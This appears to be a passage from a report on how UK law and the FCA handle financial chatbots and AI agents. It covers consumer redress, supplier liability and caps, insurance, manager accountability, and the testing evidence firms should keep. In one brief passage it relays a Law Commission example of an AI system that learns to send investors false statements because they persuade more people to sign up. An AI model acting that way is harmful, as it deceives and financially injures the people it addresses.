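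The FCA would then choose between changing its guidance, recommending that the government change the perimeter, and leaving things as they are. New guidance would be the quickest way to reduce uncertainty. For example, the FCA could explain whether a paid subscription or a stored bank statement affects whether a chatbot falls inside the perimeter. But guidance cannot bring an activity inside the perimeter if the law leaves it out.

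Mills suggested that the FCA seek stronger powers in the longer term. One possibility is the Designated Activities Regime. Slaughter and May's *What the Mills Review says about AI in financial services* explains that this regime can apply FCA rules to a particular activity even if the business is not otherwise regulated. Under such a rule, a chatbot that named an investment might have to ask when the user needed the money, without its developer having to follow the whole rulebook for advisers. Mills also wanted the FCA to have direct powers under the 2024 consumer law that the CMA enforces.

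The FCA has so far preferred a lighter approach. On 19 October 2026, Jessica Rusu, its chief data, information and intelligence officer, called on AI providers to help consumers understand the limits of financial answers through "clear, proportionate and consistent disclaimers" (*Building the future of finance in the age of AI*, 2026). According to EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026), she said the FCA was taking six of Mills's seven recommendations into its current work, but the regulator set no deadline for the disclaimers.

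Three days later Sara Woodroffe, the FCA's head of consumer investments, ruled out pressing for new laws, in comments quoted in Professional Adviser's *FCA stands firm on not advocating for legislative change on AI* (2026). A recommendation to change the perimeter therefore looks less likely, at least for now.

There is a reasonable case for waiting. The FCA has good evidence that people misunderstand their protection but much less evidence of how much this harms them, and badly drafted rules could lead AI companies to block useful answers. The weakness of this approach is that if an AI company outside the perimeter ignores Rusu's request, the FCA cannot fine it under conduct rules that do not apply to it.

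Mills also raised the option of relaxing the rules for regulated firms. If AI becomes more reliable, he thinks the FCA should reconsider whether firms could use it to give more individual support. Customers could then get personal help from a company they can complain about, and might have less reason to ask ChatGPT.

### Would disclaimers change what people do?

It is unclear whether the disclaimers Rusu wants would change anyone's behaviour. The July survey, which is indirect evidence, found that 73% of respondents knew AI could give inaccurate information, yet 38% thought it was fine to make an investment decision based solely on what AI told them. These figures add up to 111%, so if everyone answered both questions, at least 11% held both views.

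The overlap is larger for checking sources. Since 86% understood that they should check the sources an AI refers to, at least 24% knew this and still thought it acceptable to rely solely on AI. Some of them may have seen checking its sources as part of using AI. Even so, the results suggest that another warning that "AI can make mistakes" would repeat what most young investors already know, and that some would still rely solely on AI.

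A warning about compensation might be more effective, because many people wrongly expect to be compensated. Much of the 32% who expected compensation would learn something new from "If you lose money by following this answer, you cannot go to the Financial Ombudsman Service." The warning would probably work best next to an answer that names a fund, when the user is about to decide. Trivago, by contrast, disclosed its fees behind a small button, and few of its users looked beyond the green offer.

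AI companies could test this fairly cheaply by showing the warning to a random half of the users who ask where to invest, then comparing how many in each group go on to ask about risks, open the FCA's register or look for an adviser. They could also survey both groups later about what they did with their money. Without a test like this, the FCA might persuade every provider to add a disclaimer and not know whether the disclaimers protected anyone.

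Disclaimers could also leave users worse off in one respect, because a warning that users ignore but judges take seriously mainly protects the company. When the court in Hangzhou rejected Liang's claim about the university campus, it counted the developer's warnings in the company's favour.

### When a chatbot starts to act

The FCA has taken a firmer line on AI agents, which can carry out transactions as well as answer questions. On 24 November 2026 it published *Our approach to Agentic AI*, addressed to technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms. According to Albu's *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (2026), some agents may need authorisation at launch, and others may come within the rules as their makers add features. The regulator is most concerned about agents that move money, arrange borrowing or make investment decisions.

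Stan (2026) explains in *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence* that a company cannot avoid authorisation by calling itself a technology provider. This is consistent with the activity-based perimeter and weakens the argument that a general-purpose company merely supplies a tool. Such a company's agent does more than respond to a prompt when it opens an account and buys a fund.

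Mills reports that the investment platforms Robinhood and Public already let American customers connect their own AI agents, which can trade according to criteria the customer sets. Robinhood also lets agents spend on a customer's credit card. The platforms are regulated, but the companies that make the agents may not be. In Britain, the FCA is talking to companies that want to offer personal agents, and Meta launched Muse on the day the regulator published its expectations.

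How a company earns money can also change its legal position. Mills mentions subscriptions, referral fees, paid placement and preferential routing, in which a chatbot sends users to favoured firms. The table shows how these distinctions apply to the woman saving for a flat.

| What the chatbot does | Probable position of a general-purpose provider |
|---|---|
| Explains how share funds work | Outside the perimeter |
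| Tells her to put £12,000 into a named fund | Outside on the FCA's view, though Fatchett disputes this |
| Shows her a fund whose manager paid for the placement | May break the financial promotion rules without approval or an exemption |
| Opens an account and buys the fund for her | May need authorisation |

The difference between the second and fourth rows is hard to justify from her point of view, because she loses £3,000 whether she or the agent presses the button. The stronger reason for treating agents differently is that they can act quickly and repeatedly before a person notices a mistake. O'Hanlon (2026) reports in *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* that on 30 November the FCA added examples of good and poor practice and said that agents need clear limits. A £500 spending limit would have capped her first loss, whereas a disclaimer might not have stopped it.

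### What a harmed user can still try

The woman could first complain to the chatbot company, which might refund her subscription. If it refuses to pay for the investment loss, she has no ombudsman to turn to and would have to consider a court claim.

Contract law is the most obvious basis for a claim. Under the Consumer Rights Act 2015, a business must provide a paid service with reasonable care and skill, and digital content that a consumer pays for must be of satisfactory quality, fit for purpose and as described. It is unclear whether a chatbot subscription is a service or digital content. Either way, a subscriber would have to show that the company promised more than a fluent answer that might be wrong. An advertisement for "expert help with your investments" would greatly strengthen the claim. A user of a free chatbot would usually have a weaker claim, because these rights mostly depend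 on payment.

The company would point to its terms, which may tell users not to treat answers as professional advice. That warning can affect what she was entitled to expect. But a business cannot simply exclude its duty to take reasonable care when providing a service to consumers, and a court can refuse to enforce an unfair limit on liability. Even if she won, she might get back only some of the £240 she had paid in subscriptions that year, unless she could prove that the company's breach caused the £3,000 loss.

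Misrepresentation law is unlikely to help a consumer who bought a fund because a general-purpose chatbot recommended it. Section 2(1) of the Misrepresentation Act 1967 covers a false statement that leads someone into a contract with the business that made it, and she bought the fund from somebody else. The section might apply if the chatbot's provider had misled her into buying her subscription. For negligent misstatement, she would have to show that the provider took responsibility for the answer. That is much harder than it was for Moffatt, who had asked an airline about its own fares. She would also have difficulty if every fact in the answer was true and only the recommendation was bad.

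Mills accepts that consumer protection law may provide redress in some cases outside financial regulation. He cites a 2025 Law Commission paper which found that the law's effectiveness depends on context and that it may need reform. The CMA could act against a chatbot company that repeatedly misled consumers, but it would be less likely to do so over one unsuitable recommendation.

Winning the argument about the perimeter might not help her much either. If a court agreed with Fatchett that the company had given regulated advice without authorisation, the company could face serious penalties. Under section 26 of the Financial Services and Markets Act, she could probably recover what she had paid the company and be compensated for any loss that payment caused. But she paid the £12,000 to a fund, so it is doubtful whether section 26 would cover the £3,000. The Ombudsman still could not help,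 because it generally covers only authorised firms.

A consumer who loses money on a chatbot's bad advice may have the best chance of recovering it if a regulated firm also made a mistake. If an investment platform misdescribed the fund's risk, for example, she could complain about the platform to the Ombudsman for free. If the chatbot's bad advice was the only mistake, she will probably bear the loss herself.

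## Who bears the loss: the firm, its AI supplier or its managers

A regulated firm whose chatbot misleads customers will usually have to compensate them, but may be able to recover some of the cost from someone else. Many firms rent the language model behind their chatbot from a supplier such as OpenAI or Anthropic, sometimes through a smaller software company. The bank whose chatbot misquoted its exit fee owes 1,320 customers £237,600. It will want to know how much of this the supplier must pay, and its executives will want to know whether a regulator can punish them personally.

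### Why the bank answers for its chatbot

The customers cannot sue the chatbot because software has no legal personality. The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper by the body that recommends law reform in England and Wales, says a court must instead find a person or company to hold accountable. The paper also raises the "potentially radical option" of giving AI systems some form of legal personality. This would help the bank's customers only if the chatbot also had the £237,600 needed to pay them.

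The UKJT expects courts to treat a service chatbot's statements as the deploying firm's own. According to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, the UKJT thinks the model's developer probably makes no statement to the customer. On this view, Air Canada's apparent suggestion that its chatbot was a separate entity would fail in England too. The Law Gazette quotes Matthew Lavy, one of the UKJT's drafters, as saying there is always "someone who has decided to deploy AI".

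Even if a chatbot's words are treated as the bank's own, a bank that did everything properly could be liable in negligence for a clerk's mistake but not for the same mistake by its chatbot. An employer is vicariously liable for a careless employee, even if it chose and trained that employee well. But vicarious liability requires another legal person who has done something wrong, so the UKJT concluded that nobody can be vicariously liable for an AI. A customer suing for negligence therefore has to show that people were careless, such as the staff who tested the chatbot.

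The UKJT's final statement partly closes this gap. Mishcon de Reya note that it added a discussion of "non-delegable" duties, which a person or organisation cannot discharge by handing the work to someone else. A hospital has such a duty to treat patients safely, so an NHS trust could be liable for a faulty diagnostic tool even if it took every reasonable precaution. The UKJT's examples concern physical safety, and a court would probably not extend these duties to a bank's exit fee. The Financial Ombudsman Service matters more to the bank's customers, because it can order compensation without finding negligence.

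### Whose knowledge counts when a program acts

Some claims depend on what the firm knew or believed. A customer who alleges deceit, for example, has to show that someone knew the statement was false or did not care whether it was true. The Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) is the best-known judgment on how to determine knowledge or belief when a firm acts through software.

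Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it using software designed almost entirely by its director, Maxime Boonen. In April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update its own pricing program, which then could not read prices from other exchanges. As a result, B2C2's software sold ether, a cryptocurrency, for 10 bitcoins each, about 250 times the market rate. Boonen had set that fallback price for times when the exchange had too few orders. In 13 trades, B2C2 received roughly 3,093 bitcoins for ether worth about 12 bitcoins.

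Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued. Quoine argued that the contracts were invalid because the other traders had been mistaken about the price. This defence required that B2C2 knew about the mistake or had reason to know, but none of B2C2's staff knew about the trades when they happened.

The majority looked at what the programmer, Boonen, knew from the time he wrote the program until the software made the contracts. They asked whether he knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken trader would ever accept his price, and whether he was trying to exploit such a mistake. He had set the price so that the software could keep running, and Quoine lost on this point. Lord Mance dissented and would have asked what a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have thought of the trades.

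English courts do not have to follow *Quoine*, and its reasoning suits a scripted chatbot better than a generative one. The majority emphasised that B2C2's software was deterministic, meaning the same input always produced the same output. If a bank employee writes the wrong exit fee into a script, a court can ask what she knew when she wrote it. With a generative chatbot, the engineers who trained the model probably knew nothing about the bank's fees, and the staff who knew the fees had not seen the answer.

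Under the majority's reasoning, if a firm learns about a mistake after launching its software and leaves the software running to take advantage of it, a court can still take that later knowledge into account. Suppose the bank's 40,000 chats were spread evenly over four months, and a customer reported the wrong fee at the end of the first. If the bank did nothing, £178,200 of the £237,600 loss arose after it had been told. The later customers would have a much better argument that the bank was at least reckless.

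Lord Mance's approach would help customers more. A court could ask what an honest bank clerk who knew the fees would have thought on reading the chatbot's answer. She would have known at once that it was wrong.

The Law Commission gives a more worrying example of a possible gap in the law. A company lets an AI system write to investors, and the system learns that false statements persuade more of them to sign up. It is a crime to induce people to invest by knowingly or recklessly making false statements, but nobody at the company has read the messages. A prosecutor might be unable to prove that anyone knew about the false statements or took an unreasonable risk. The investors could still have civil claims, since many of these do not require dishonesty.

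### What the bank can recover from its supplier

The bank cannot reduce what it owes customers by blaming its supplier. Under the FCA's outsourcing rules, a bank that outsources an important function remains fully responsible for meeting its regulatory obligations, and the arrangement must not change its duties to its clients. The FCA repeated this principle for AI in November 2026. As Albu reports, responsibility stays with the firm and its senior managers whether they build a system or buy it.

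What the bank can recover from its AI supplier depends mainly on their contract. A warranty is a promise about the service, for example that the supplier has tested it properly. To recover under a warranty, the bank has to show that the supplier broke the promise and that this caused the loss. An indemnity is a promise to cover a particular kind of loss, and it can be more valuable because the bank may not need to prove a breach. A liability cap limits what the supplier pays under either, unless the contract makes an exception.

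| What happened | Supplier pays | Bank bears |
|---|---|---|
| The bank left an old fee page online, and the supplier did nothing wrong | £0 | £237,600 |
| The supplier broke a warranty, and its cap is £100,000 | £100,000 | £137,600 |
| The supplier broke a warranty, and its cap is a year's fees of £24,000 | £24,000 | £213,600 |
| The supplier gave an uncapped indemnity for wrong answers | £237,600 | £0 |

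Liability caps based on fees are common. In 2025, the standard business terms of both OpenAI and Anthropic generally limited liability to what the customer had paid over the previous 12 months. Both companies offered to defend business customers against intellectual property claims, but not against claims that an answer was wrong. Large banks can negotiate better terms.

A cap based on fees gives the bank little protection when the service is cheap. If the bank pays 5p a chat for 480,000 chats a year, a cap equal to its annual fees is £24,000, although a single wrong answer about a mortgage could cost a customer thousands of pounds. A cap may also apply to the total of all claims in a year. If the bank had two errors as expensive as the exit fee and a £100,000 annual cap, it would bear £375,200 of the £475,200 loss.

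The supplier may also dispute the amount. If the bank avoids investigating each case by paying 200 customers who would have left anyway, the supplier can reasonably argue that the bank chose to spend this £36,000. English courts can refuse to enforce an unreasonable cap on liability in a supplier's standard terms, but this protection is weaker for some international contracts.

Proving who caused the error may be harder than interpreting the contract. According to Enyo Law, the UKJT recognised that nobody in an AI supply chain can see all of it. The supplier may not know which documents the bank gave the chatbot, and the bank cannot see how the model used them. Enyo Law advises parties to consider early whether audit logs and testing records exist and how to preserve them.

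The bank might also have a claim outside the contract. The Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978 lets someone who is liable for a loss recover a share from anyone else who is liable for the same loss. The UKJT suggests that an NHS trust could use the Act against the developer of a faulty diagnostic tool. The Act would probably not help the bank, because it applies only if the supplier is also liable to the customers, and a supplier usually isn't liable to them for purely financial losses.

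A small company that builds chatbots for banks may be in the worst position. It might promise the bank accurate answers while renting a model from a supplier that makes no such promise. A&O Shearman calls such companies the "squeezed middle" because they can face claims from their customers that they can't pass on to the supplier. If the bank's claim bankrupts the company, the bank bears most of the loss.

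### Insurance for wrong answers

Some insurers now sell cover for chatbot errors. The Financial Times reported in May 2025 that insurers at Lloyd's of London had launched a policy developed by Armilla, a start-up that assesses AI systems. It covers legal claims over an AI tool that underperforms, but pays only if the tool does worse than the insurer originally expected. If Armilla's assessment had found that the bank's chatbot misquoted fees 6% of the time, the bank might get nothing for the exit-fee error because the chatbot had performed as expected. The policy is better suited to a chatbot that was 99% accurate when first tested and then got worse.

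Other insurers have moved towards excluding AI. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wordings for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. These exclusions matter less to the bank, since general liability insurance mainly covers injury and property damage. The American insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a broader exclusion that is more relevant, because it applies to professional liability policies, which can cover customers' financial losses.

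A bank whose insurance policy does not mention AI may be covered for a chatbot's mistake just as it would be for a clerk's. It should confirm this with its insurer before it needs to claim. If the policy paid everything above a £50,000 excess, the bank's £137,600 share would fall to £50,000, though its next premium would probably rise.

### Why customers can rarely sue the supplier

*Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932), the founding case of modern negligence law, involved a claim against a company further up the supply chain. A woman said she had become ill after drinking ginger beer from a bottle that contained a snail. A friend had bought the drink for her, and the House of Lords held that she could sue the manufacturer despite having no contract with it.

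The bank's customers cannot simply bring the same claim as her because they suffered no injury or damage to property. English courts are generally unwilling to award damages in negligence for pure financial loss. In *Spartan Steel v Martin* (1973), contractors cut a power cable and stopped work at a factory. The owners recovered £368 for metal spoiled in the furnace and £400 for the lost profit on it, but not the £1,767 of profit they lost because they could not process more metal while the power was off. Lord Denning worried that if such losses were recoverable, a single power cut could lead to endless claims.

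A model supplier could face a similar problem, since one fault might affect thousands of businesses and millions of their customers, causing losses whose size the supplier could not predict. Limiting customers' claims against the supplier is easier to defend when they can already claim against the bank.

The main exception is for someone who takes responsibility for a statement, which is why a misled customer may be able to sue the bank. She would find it very hard to show that the supplier also took responsibility, because the chatbot has the bank's name on it and she may never have heard of the supplier.

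The UKJT thinks a developer is more likely to owe a duty of care if its product has a narrow purpose and it should know that errors are likely, harmful and hard for users to notice. A company that sells a chatbot for answering questions about mortgage charges fits that description better than the developer of a general-purpose model. The UKJT also suggests that a developer may be more likely to owe a duty if it has issued updates to fix earlier risks. This seems to give developers a reason not to issue updates, but A&O Shearman think the danger of leaving a known fault in place will probably outweigh it.

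Even a customer with a good legal argument is unlikely to sue over an average loss of £180. Counsel's *Chatbots duty of care* suggests that claims over chatbots' negligent misstatements may be impractical to litigate, which would leave the law unsettled.

### What product liability law leaves out

Product liability law makes producers pay for some kinds of harm without proof of carelessness, but it does not cover the exit fee either. The UK's Consumer Protection Act 1987 covers death, personal injury and damage to private property, and the UKJT thinks the Act generally applies to AI only if the AI is part of a physical product. The Law Commission announced a review in July 2025 and has said the current rules have "not kept pace" with digital technology, according to Freshfields.

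The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product in its own right. In some cases a court can presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, unless the producer proves otherwise. These presumptions could help someone who cannot find out how a language model works.

But the revised directive covers only death, injury, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data. Its introduction states that pure economic loss does not by itself trigger liability. A customer in Dublin who paid a €180 exit fee because of a chatbot's wrong answer would therefore have no claim under it.

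The burst-pipe case would be less clear in the EU, because water damaged the woman's house. She could argue that she would have drained the pipes if the chatbot had told her about the 30-day exclusion. The producer would reply that the pipe caused the damage and that the directive does not treat information as a product. In a 2021 case under the old directive, a newspaper told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. The EU's Court of Justice held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. It is uncertain whether this reasoning protects the producer of software that writes its own bad advice.

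The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022, which would have made fault-based claims easier to prove, for example by sometimes letting courts presume that a company's fault had caused an AI system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal. The withdrawal probably made little difference to the bank's customers, because the proposal would have left each country to decide which losses people could recover.

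### When a manager is personally responsible

The Senior Managers Regime lets regulators punish senior managers as well as the firm, but it does not let customers claim money from those managers. A regulator can take action against a senior manager if it proves that the firm broke a rule in her area of responsibility and that she did not take the steps reasonably expected of someone in her position to prevent it. A wrong answer from the chatbot is not enough on its own, because the firm may not have broken a rule, and its managers may have acted reasonably even if it did.

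A TSB case shows how the test works when a supplier is involved. In 2018 the bank moved its customers to a new computer system built by SABIS, another company in its group, and many could not get into their accounts. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks' safety and soundness, fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. It found that he had not taken reasonable steps to make sure TSB supervised SABIS properly. TSB had by then paid customers £32.7 million in redress.

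A manager in charge of a chatbot could face a similar accusation if she accepted the supplier's assurances without checking them. In October 2026 the FCA shared examples of good and poor practice with AI and warned of overreliance on AI providers (O'Hanlon, 2026, *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers*).

No firm told Mills that the accountability model should change, though many were considering how to keep complying as they automated more of their work. Mills agrees that the regime still applies, but he expects accountability to become harder to trace as AI systems become more independent, especially where models change over time and firms depend on outside suppliers.

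The test is simplest to apply when a manager approves something specific, such as a script containing the wrong fee. Suppose she instead approves a chatbot in January after careful testing, and the supplier changes the model in March. By the time her team notices the errors in April, hundreds of customers have paid the fee. She did not choose the new model and may not have known about it. A regulator would have to consider both the contract and her supervision, and ask whether she should have insisted on advance notice of changes.

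Responsibility within the bank may also be unclear. One executive might run the technology department that bought the chatbot, another savings accounts and a third complaints. If each assumed that someone else was checking the chatbot's answers about fees, all three could have a plausible excuse. The bank can avoid this by deciding before launch which of them is responsible for the chatbot's answers.

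At Mills's highest level of AI independence, people only set limits and monitor results. A manager who oversees 50 clerks can read some of their letters, but she cannot follow an agent that makes thousands of decisions an hour. Mills thinks firms will need a clearer account of what human oversight involves. Until they have one, regulators may punish managers for errors they could not have caught, or excuse managers who chose systems they could not supervise.

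### The FCA's statement on AI agents

Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) quotes the FCA's statement of 24 November 2026, which expressed concern that AI could "blur the boundary between regulated and unregulated activity". The FCA expects regulated firms to show that they understand how independently their systems can act, what risks this creates, and which controls they need in real time and under stress.

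According to Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026), firms must consider whether their own systems and their commercial partners' systems are resilient. They must also establish how customers authorise transactions and whether customers understand how much authority they have given an agent. The FCA's separate consumer guidance describes several ways to give that authority, including approving each transaction and letting the agent act within preset limits.

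Firms should also prepare for customers who use their own AI agents. The FCA wants firms to work out how they will recognise an agent, what the customer has allowed it to do, and how the customer can get help if something goes wrong. It also asks firms to consider whether to accept payments instructed by agents at all, and what liabilities they would take on if they did.

Customers' use of their own AI agents could make it harder to decide who bears a loss. Suppose a customer's agent asks the bank's chatbot about the exit fee, is told there is none, and closes her account. She loses £180 without seeing the wrong answer. The bank could argue that she did not rely on its statement. But if the chatbot's statements count as the bank's, it seems only fair that her agent's reliance on them should count as hers. If the chatbot gave the correct fee and her agent misread it, the bank did nothing wrong,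 and she would have to complain to the company that supplied the agent.

Technology providers have to work out whether their agents need authorisation, for example because the agents provide payment services, credit broking or financial advice. Albu reports that the FCA acknowledged this can be complex where a model relies on personal context. The FCA plans an "Agentic Policy Sprint" with firms, technology companies and policymakers. Its statement does not require an unregulated model supplier to share the cost of redress with the bank that uses its model.

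### Should suppliers share the cost?

There are good reasons to make the deploying firm compensate customers first. The bank chose to use a chatbot, decided what it could answer, and can switch it off. It knows its fees and customers, and it kept the exit fees that customers paid because of the error. A customer also needs one place to complain. If she had to work out whether the bank, a software company or a model supplier had caused the mistake, she would probably give up before she recovered £180.

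The argument for sharing the cost is strongest when the supplier changes the model. Suppose the bank's chatbot misquoted the exit fee in 0.5% of chats until an update the bank knew nothing about raised the rate to 6%. At the old rate, 110 of the 40,000 customers would have relied on a wrong answer and lost a total of £19,800. The update therefore caused the other £217,800 in losses. The bank could have noticed the problem sooner, but only the supplier could have tested the new model before releasing it.

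The Law Commission says one purpose of product liability law is to give responsibility to those best able to reduce harm and insure against it. Here, that suggests the supplier should bear losses from the first few days after an unannounced update, and the bank should bear an increasing share of later losses, because by then it could have tested the new model or stopped using it.

A large bank can demand a contract that gives it notice of changes, the right to keep using the old model while it tests the new one, and a higher cap on the supplier's liability for losses that follow an unannounced update. A credit union with 3,000 members will probably have to accept the supplier's standard terms. Mills warns that AI could leave firms dependent on suppliers with market power, and that smaller firms may struggle to get advanced technology on fair terms.

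Unlimited liability could bankrupt an AI supplier. If a supplier earned £1,000 a year from each of 2,000 small firms and one bad update cost each firm £20,000, the supplier would owe £40 million on annual revenue of £2 million. Because of that risk, suppliers might raise their prices sharply or refuse to serve financial firms. Insurers would also be wary of a risk that could produce 2,000 claims on the same day.

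A more modest rule would leave the customer's claim against the deploying firm unchanged, but require suppliers to give financial firms notice of significant model changes and time to test them. A supplier that failed to do so could have to pay more than its liability cap, up to a fixed multiple of its fees. At ten times the annual fee, the supplier in this example would owe each firm up to £10,000, half of the firm's loss. The supplier would still owe £20 million if every firm claimed, so the multiple might have to be lower, or the supplier would need insurance. The Treasury can already bring critical suppliers under the financial regulators' supervision, but that regime is meant to prevent disruption to the financial system and does not determine who pays for a wrong answer.

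If the credit union bears the whole cost, a large enough error could put it out of business. The Financial Services Compensation Scheme might then pay some of the members' claims. Other regulated firms fund the scheme through a levy, so they would cover part of the loss while the model supplier paid nothing.

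## What evidence would show adequate controls

A firm will need records of how it tested and supervised its chatbot if it wants to recover money from its AI supplier, defend a negligence claim or show that a manager took reasonable steps. Air Canada produced no such records and lost its case. Since October 2026, British financial firms have had some official help in deciding which records to keep.

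### The FCA's examples of good and poor practice

In the Treasury Committee's *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026), published on 20 January, MPs asked the FCA to issue practical guidance by the end of the year on consumer protection and on how much senior managers are expected to know about AI. According to Insurance Journal's *Britain Needs ‘AI Stress Tests’ for Financial Services, Lawmakers Say* (2026), they also called for AI-specific stress tests to prepare firms for market shocks that automated systems might cause.

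The FCA had argued that its existing rules were flexible enough, as Linklaters' *FCA set deadline for giving UK firms more AI guidance* explains. Firms welcomed the lack of AI-specific rules but struggled to apply the existing ones to new situations, according to LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026), which reproduces a summary by the law firm Latham & Watkins.

The FCA published its response on 19 October and updated it on 1 December. The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) collects examples of good practice and areas for improvement from the regulator's supervision of firms, discussions with industry and AI testing programmes. The examples cover three areas.

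Evidence on consumer outcomes covers the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, and includes test results for different groups of customers. A bank following this approach would check its chatbot's answers to recently bereaved customers separately from its answers to everyone else.

The governance examples cover who is responsible for an AI system. For a chatbot, that means naming the person who can approve a new topic or switch the chatbot off.

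Resilience includes preparing for disruption, and the FCA repeats that firms remain responsible for AI services they buy from others. If a supplier's model stops working on the last day a customer can cancel a policy, the insurer needs to give her another way to cancel.

The examples add no new requirements, as EconoTimes reports, so a firm does not break a rule just by doing something different. They could still affect the result of a dispute. The Consumer Duty's standard is what a prudent firm would have done, and an ombudsman can consider good industry practice. A bank that ignored a published example would need a good explanation. The examples should matter much less for answers a chatbot gave before the FCA published the examples.

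Lawyers differ on how much the examples help. Rundle (2026), in *BCLP lawyer David Rundle*, argues that they shed little light on what the FCA expects. Latham & Watkins is more positive, and advises firms to compare each use of AI with the examples and be ready to prove that they meet the FCA's expectations. It also expects closer scrutiny. Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reports that other lawyers expect enforcement, and that the FCA has detected failings at more than 200 financial companies.

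Rundle has a point, at least for chatbots. Examples that add no requirements cannot set a binding pass mark, so a bank still has to decide how many tests are enough and which errors matter most.

### Building the evidence file

A good evidence file would let someone outside the firm check the firm's claims about its chatbot. It could contain nine kinds of record, each useful for answering a different allegation.

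| Record | What it contains | Allegation it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Approved scope and sources | Permitted topics, the documents the chatbot uses, and who checks them | The chatbot used outdated documents or gave advice without permission |
| Pre-launch tests | Questions, correct answers, results, and the firm's response to failures | The firm launched the chatbot carelessly |
| Results by customer group | Errors and outcomes for groups such as bereaved customers | Good averages hid harm to vulnerable people |
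| Change log | Dated changes to the model, instructions and documents, with approvals | The firm changed the chatbot without checking it |
| Transcripts | Each full chat, with the versions of the model and documents in use | The firm cannot prove what it told the customer |
| Live monitoring | Chats reviewed, errors found, and response times | The firm stopped checking after launch |
| Handover to staff | Waiting times, failed requests for a person, and whether staff saw the chat | Customers could not get help |
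| Complaint analysis | Complaints about the chatbot, with dates and causes | The firm knew about the error and did nothing |
| Corrections | The repair, the retest, the customers contacted and the redress paid | The firm fixed the chatbot but left customers out of pocket |

The insurer in the burst-pipe example could show that home insurance was an approved topic and that the chatbot had the current policy wording. That would answer an allegation that the chatbot used an old policy, but the insurer would also need tests to show that the chatbot interpreted the wording correctly.

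Staff who know the product should write the correct answers before anyone runs the test, because a fluent wrong answer is easy to accept when there is nothing to compare it with. The questions should use customers' own words and include mistaken assumptions, such as a £25,000 ISA allowance. Developers should not see all the questions in advance, or they may improve the chatbot's answers only to those questions.

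Firms have struggled to produce this kind of evidence for simpler communications. Financial Institutions News reports that the FCA praised some firms for testing communications before and after launch but criticised others for weak evidence of testing. The findings were not specific to AI.

Test records can also count against a firm that launches its chatbot despite the errors they show. This might tempt some firms to test less, but not having tested is a poor defence. An ombudsman could ask why an insurer had never tested its chatbot on an obvious question about empty houses.

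A transcript should include the words on the customer's screen, the version of the model, the firm's instructions to the model, the passages the chatbot retrieved and any account data it used. A missing transcript is hard to replace because a generative chatbot may answer the same question differently six months later. The regulator may also get better at reading transcripts in bulk. According to WilmerHale's *AI and the UK Financial Conduct Authority* (2026), the FCA is trialling AI to review live enforcement data.

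The change log helps to explain why errors began. Suppose reviewers find 4 wrong answers in 2,000 randomly chosen chats in February and 18 in 2,000 in March. If the error rate had stayed the same, a gap at least this large would appear in only about one in 230 such comparisons. The log shows that staff rewrote the savings pages on 27 February and the supplier replaced the model on 1 March. The bank could find out which change was responsible by running the failed questions on the old model with the new pages. The answer would also matter for any claim against the supplier.

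Handover figures are easy to misread. A bank might report that 90% of chats ended without a handover to staff, although some of the customers had given up. It could check by counting how many customers in that 90% phoned about the same problem within two days, and by reading a sample of abandoned chats.

As PPI showed, complaints cannot measure how common an error is. They are better at revealing expensive errors, because a customer who has lost £8,000 is likely to complain. The most important entries in the complaint record are often the date someone first reported the error and the date the firm stopped it.

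The firm should also record mistakes it caught before anyone lost money. EconoTimes reports that Jessica Rusu of the FCA wants major incident reporting to cover significant AI failures and near misses. If the insurer discovers in July, before any pipes have frozen, that its chatbot's answer about empty houses was wrong, it has time to write to the 400 customers who received it.

### Checking what happened to customers

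Outcome testing checks what happened to customers as well as whether the firm followed its procedure. For a chatbot, this usually means linking transcripts to account records, because testing the chatbot's answers does not show what customers did next.

Suppose 5,000 borrowers ask a bank's chatbot about overpaying their mortgages, and 150 of them pay an early repayment charge within a month. Another 5,000 ask the bank's phone staff, and 50 of them pay the charge. The chatbot may have misled some borrowers, but the difference could also arise because chatbot users have larger savings or are more willing to pay the charge. The bank should read the transcripts of the 150 chatbot users who paid before it reads any others.

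Some of those transcripts may contain correct answers that customers misunderstood. "You can overpay 10% each year" is accurate, but a borrower might not know whether the year starts in January or on the anniversary of her mortgage. That answer would pass an accuracy test, but outcome testing could show that people who read it still pay the charge for exceeding the limit.

Outcome testing works badly when the harm is rare or takes years to appear. Most customers who wrongly believe their empty house is insured will never have a burst pipe, so their records will look normal. A 62-year-old who takes his whole pension in cash may not notice the effect on his income until he is 75. For questions on topics like these, the firm has to check the chatbot's answers directly.

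The bank also needs enough results from each group of customers. If 1% of chats mention a bereavement, a random sample of 3,000 will include about 30 of them. Even if all 30 answers were right, the true error rate for these customers could be almost 10%. The bank would do better to select another few hundred of these chats and report the results separately.

### What 3,000 clean tests prove

If the insurer runs 3,000 test chats and finds no errors, the chatbot may still mislead some customers. A chatbot that misled one customer in 1,000 would pass all 3,000 tests about 5% of the time, because 0.999^3000 is roughly 0.05. A perfect result would be less likely at any higher error rate.

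If a chatbot makes no errors in 3,000 tests, the 95% upper bound on its error rate is about 0.1%. The exact bound is the value of p that solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05, where n is the number of tests, and 3/n is a good approximation. If the insurer handles 2 million chats a year, an error rate of 0.1% means 2,000 wrong answers.

| Errors in 3,000 tests | Best estimate of the error rate | 95% upper bound | Wrong answers in 2 million chats at that bound |
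|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.10% | 2,000 |
| 1 | 0.03% | 0.16% | 3,200 |
| 3 | 0.10% | 0.26% | 5,200 |
| 10 | 0.33% | 0.57% | 11,300 |

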